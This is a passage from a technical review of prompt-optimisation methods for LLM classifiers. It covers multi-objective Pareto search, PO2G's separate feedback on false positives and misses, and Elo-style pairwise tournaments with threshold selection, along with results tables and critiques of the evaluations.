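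Zhao and colleagues tested ParetoPrompt on four classification datasets, but the two objectives were accuracy and the fluency of the prompt. They measured the results by hypervolume, the area of the accuracy–fluency plot that the returned prompts match or beat, so higher values are better. The table gives the mean and spread over five runs.

| Dataset | Sum of the two objectives | Reward for added hypervolume | ParetoPrompt |
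|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 76.5 ± 8.4 | 77.2 ± 6.9 | 83.0 ± 4.6 |
| SST-5 | 32.0 ± 2.1 | 36.2 ± 0.8 | 35.3 ± 0.5 |
| Yahoo | 39.8 ± 1.9 | 42.2 ± 2.6 | 48.2 ± 0.5 |
| Yelp-5 | 35.5 ± 2.8 | 40.4 ± 2.6 | 40.6 ± 2.1 |

ParetoPrompt had a clear lead only on Yahoo. It held up better than these two methods when training and the final test used different measures of fluency. In that case, its hypervolume on Yahoo fell to 35.5, compared with 21.2 for the sum. The search needed about 3.1 million model queries for a two-class task. It also used small, old models and prompts of only five tokens, so the results are weak evidence about current LLMs.

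More recent methods search over ordinary written prompts. Büssing, Schlager and colleagues (2026), in *MO-CAPO*, optimise accuracy and the cost of running the prompt, including the tokens the model generates. MO-CAPO tests each new prompt on successive blocks of examples and stops early if a similar prompt on the current front dominates it. They compared it with a standard evolutionary method on four tasks with three models. Two of the tasks were classification (news topics and whether a sentence is subjective). MO-CAPO did best in eight of the 12 combinations and the standard method in three. The unoptimised prompts did best in the remaining one, classifying news topics with Mistral.

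The winner's curse also affects fronts, because a prompt on the front for the development data may be dominated on test data, as Büssing and colleagues note. For their main measure, they therefore choose prompts on the development data for 500 different preferences between accuracy and cost, then score those prompts on the test data. A search also needs enough candidates in each round. *MAGE* (2026), whose three objectives include accuracy and prompt length, found that three candidates differed too little in accuracy for Pareto selection to be useful, while five were enough.

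None of these experiments used precision and recall as the competing objectives. *MOPrompt* (2025) also trades error rate against prompt length. A user could still build a precision–recall front from any ordinary search by recording both scores for every candidate, which requires no extra model calls. The front would need pruning, because a prompt that labels everything positive belongs on it unless another prompt also reaches 100% recall with higher precision.

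A front displays the available operating points. It shows an improved trade-off only if the new prompts dominate old ones on held-out data.

### Separate feedback for misses and false alarms

The objectives above change how a search selects prompts. PO2G, an optimiser from *Prompt Optimization with Two Gradients for Classification in Large Language Models* (2025), changes how it writes them. ProTeGi gives its critic misses and false alarms together, while PO2G separates them:

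1. It runs the current prompt on all the training examples and sorts the errors into false positives and misses.
2. It groups similar errors of each kind into five clusters and takes the most central example from each.
3. One LLM call explains how the prompt should exclude a false positive, and a different one explains how it should include a missed positive.
4. Another call turns each piece of feedback into a new prompt. PO2G keeps the most accurate prompt of each kind.
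5. The two most accurate prompts in each round become the starting points for the next. After six rounds, PO2G returns the prompt with the highest training accuracy from any round.

One example used both kinds of feedback to improve a prompt for deciding whether a passage contained an obligation. Training accuracy rose from 74.5% to 82.5% after feedback on misses, to 89.0% after feedback on false positives, and to 91.0% after further feedback on misses. But feedback on false positives does not always produce a narrower prompt. The first prompt written from it asked about any "explicit or implied reference to obligations", which is broader than the original question, and accuracy fell to 64.0%.

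A comparison of PO2G with ProTeGi covered nine public tasks, using GPT-4o-mini with 200 training and 200 test examples for each. After three rounds, PO2G's average accuracy was almost 89%, significantly higher than ProTeGi's (p = 0.026). After six rounds, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.71), and PO2G had used about 17,200 model calls to ProTeGi's 14,600. PO2G therefore seems to reach a similar result in fewer rounds, although each round usually takes more model calls.

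PO2G selected prompts by accuracy, but precision, recall and F1 for the positive class all rose over the six rounds on seven legal tasks. Its final average F1 was 0.84, higher than ProTeGi's. When precision and recall both rise on the same data, the prompt has improved the trade-off between them instead of raising one by lowering the other. However, the training and test examples for these tasks were identical, so the result shows that PO2G can fit a set of examples but gives no evidence of how it would perform on new documents.

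The comparison also cannot show that separating the errors caused the gains, because PO2G differs from ProTeGi in other ways, such as clustering the errors and scoring each prompt on the full training set. The researchers tested PO2G without clustering, but not with the two kinds of feedback merged. Separate feedback is therefore a plausible but unproven way to correct a lopsided prompt.

### Ranking first and choosing the threshold afterwards

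Yoon and colleagues avoid the fixed operating point of a yes-or-no prompt by asking the model to compare two items and choose the one more likely to be positive. They convert the results into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. All items start near 1,000. After a comparison between A and B, A's new rating is

e_A + 32 × (w − P), where P = 1 / (1 + 10^((e_B − e_A)/400)).

Here w is 1 if A wins and 0 if it loses, and P is A's expected chance of winning. If two items have equal ratings, the winner gains 16 points. An item rated 1,000 that beats one rated 1,200 gains about 24. After several rounds the ratings rank the whole dataset, and the user can set a threshold anywhere in that order.

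The next table compares the plain yes-or-no prompts with the tournaments. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive ranks above a randomly chosen negative. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, d′ = √2 × z(AUROC), so we can compare the tournaments' discrimination with that of the plain prompts.

| Model and task | F1, plain | F1, tournament | AUROC, tournament | d′, plain | d′, tournament |
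|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, CoLA | 67.1% | 86.6% | 0.831 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, CoLA | 89.5% | 91.0% | 0.928 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Llama, CliniFact | 50.2% | 66.7% | 0.852 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, CliniFact | 70.1% | 75.3% | 0.883 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

These F1 scores come from the paper's results table. The text of the paper gives different figures, apparently because it sometimes reports AUROC or accuracy values as F1.

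F1 rose in every case, but d′ rose clearly only for Llama on CoLA. In the other three, the tournament's ranking seems to have separated the classes about as well as the plain prompt did, and the gain came from a better threshold. For Llama on CliniFact, moving to the best point on the plain prompt's estimated curve would by itself raise F1 from 50% to about 65%. Even for Llama on CoLA, always answering "yes" would give an F1 of 82%, so much of the gain did not require telling the classes apart.

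The tournament scores are also biased upward, because Yoon and colleagues chose each threshold on the same data they used to calculate F1 and reported the round with the highest AUROC. A fair test would set the threshold and the number of rounds on one sample and measure F1 on another.

The main drawback is the computation required. Each round takes about as much as classifying the whole dataset once, and AUROC levelled off only after 10 to 20 rounds. To classify a new item, the user would also have to run several comparisons with rated items.

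Asking the model for a graded rating takes fewer passes, because one pass gives several possible thresholds. *SESR-Eval* did this for paper screening. Recall fell as the threshold became stricter, while precision rose from 0.12 to the suggested level of 0.50, which it reached only at the strictest setting.
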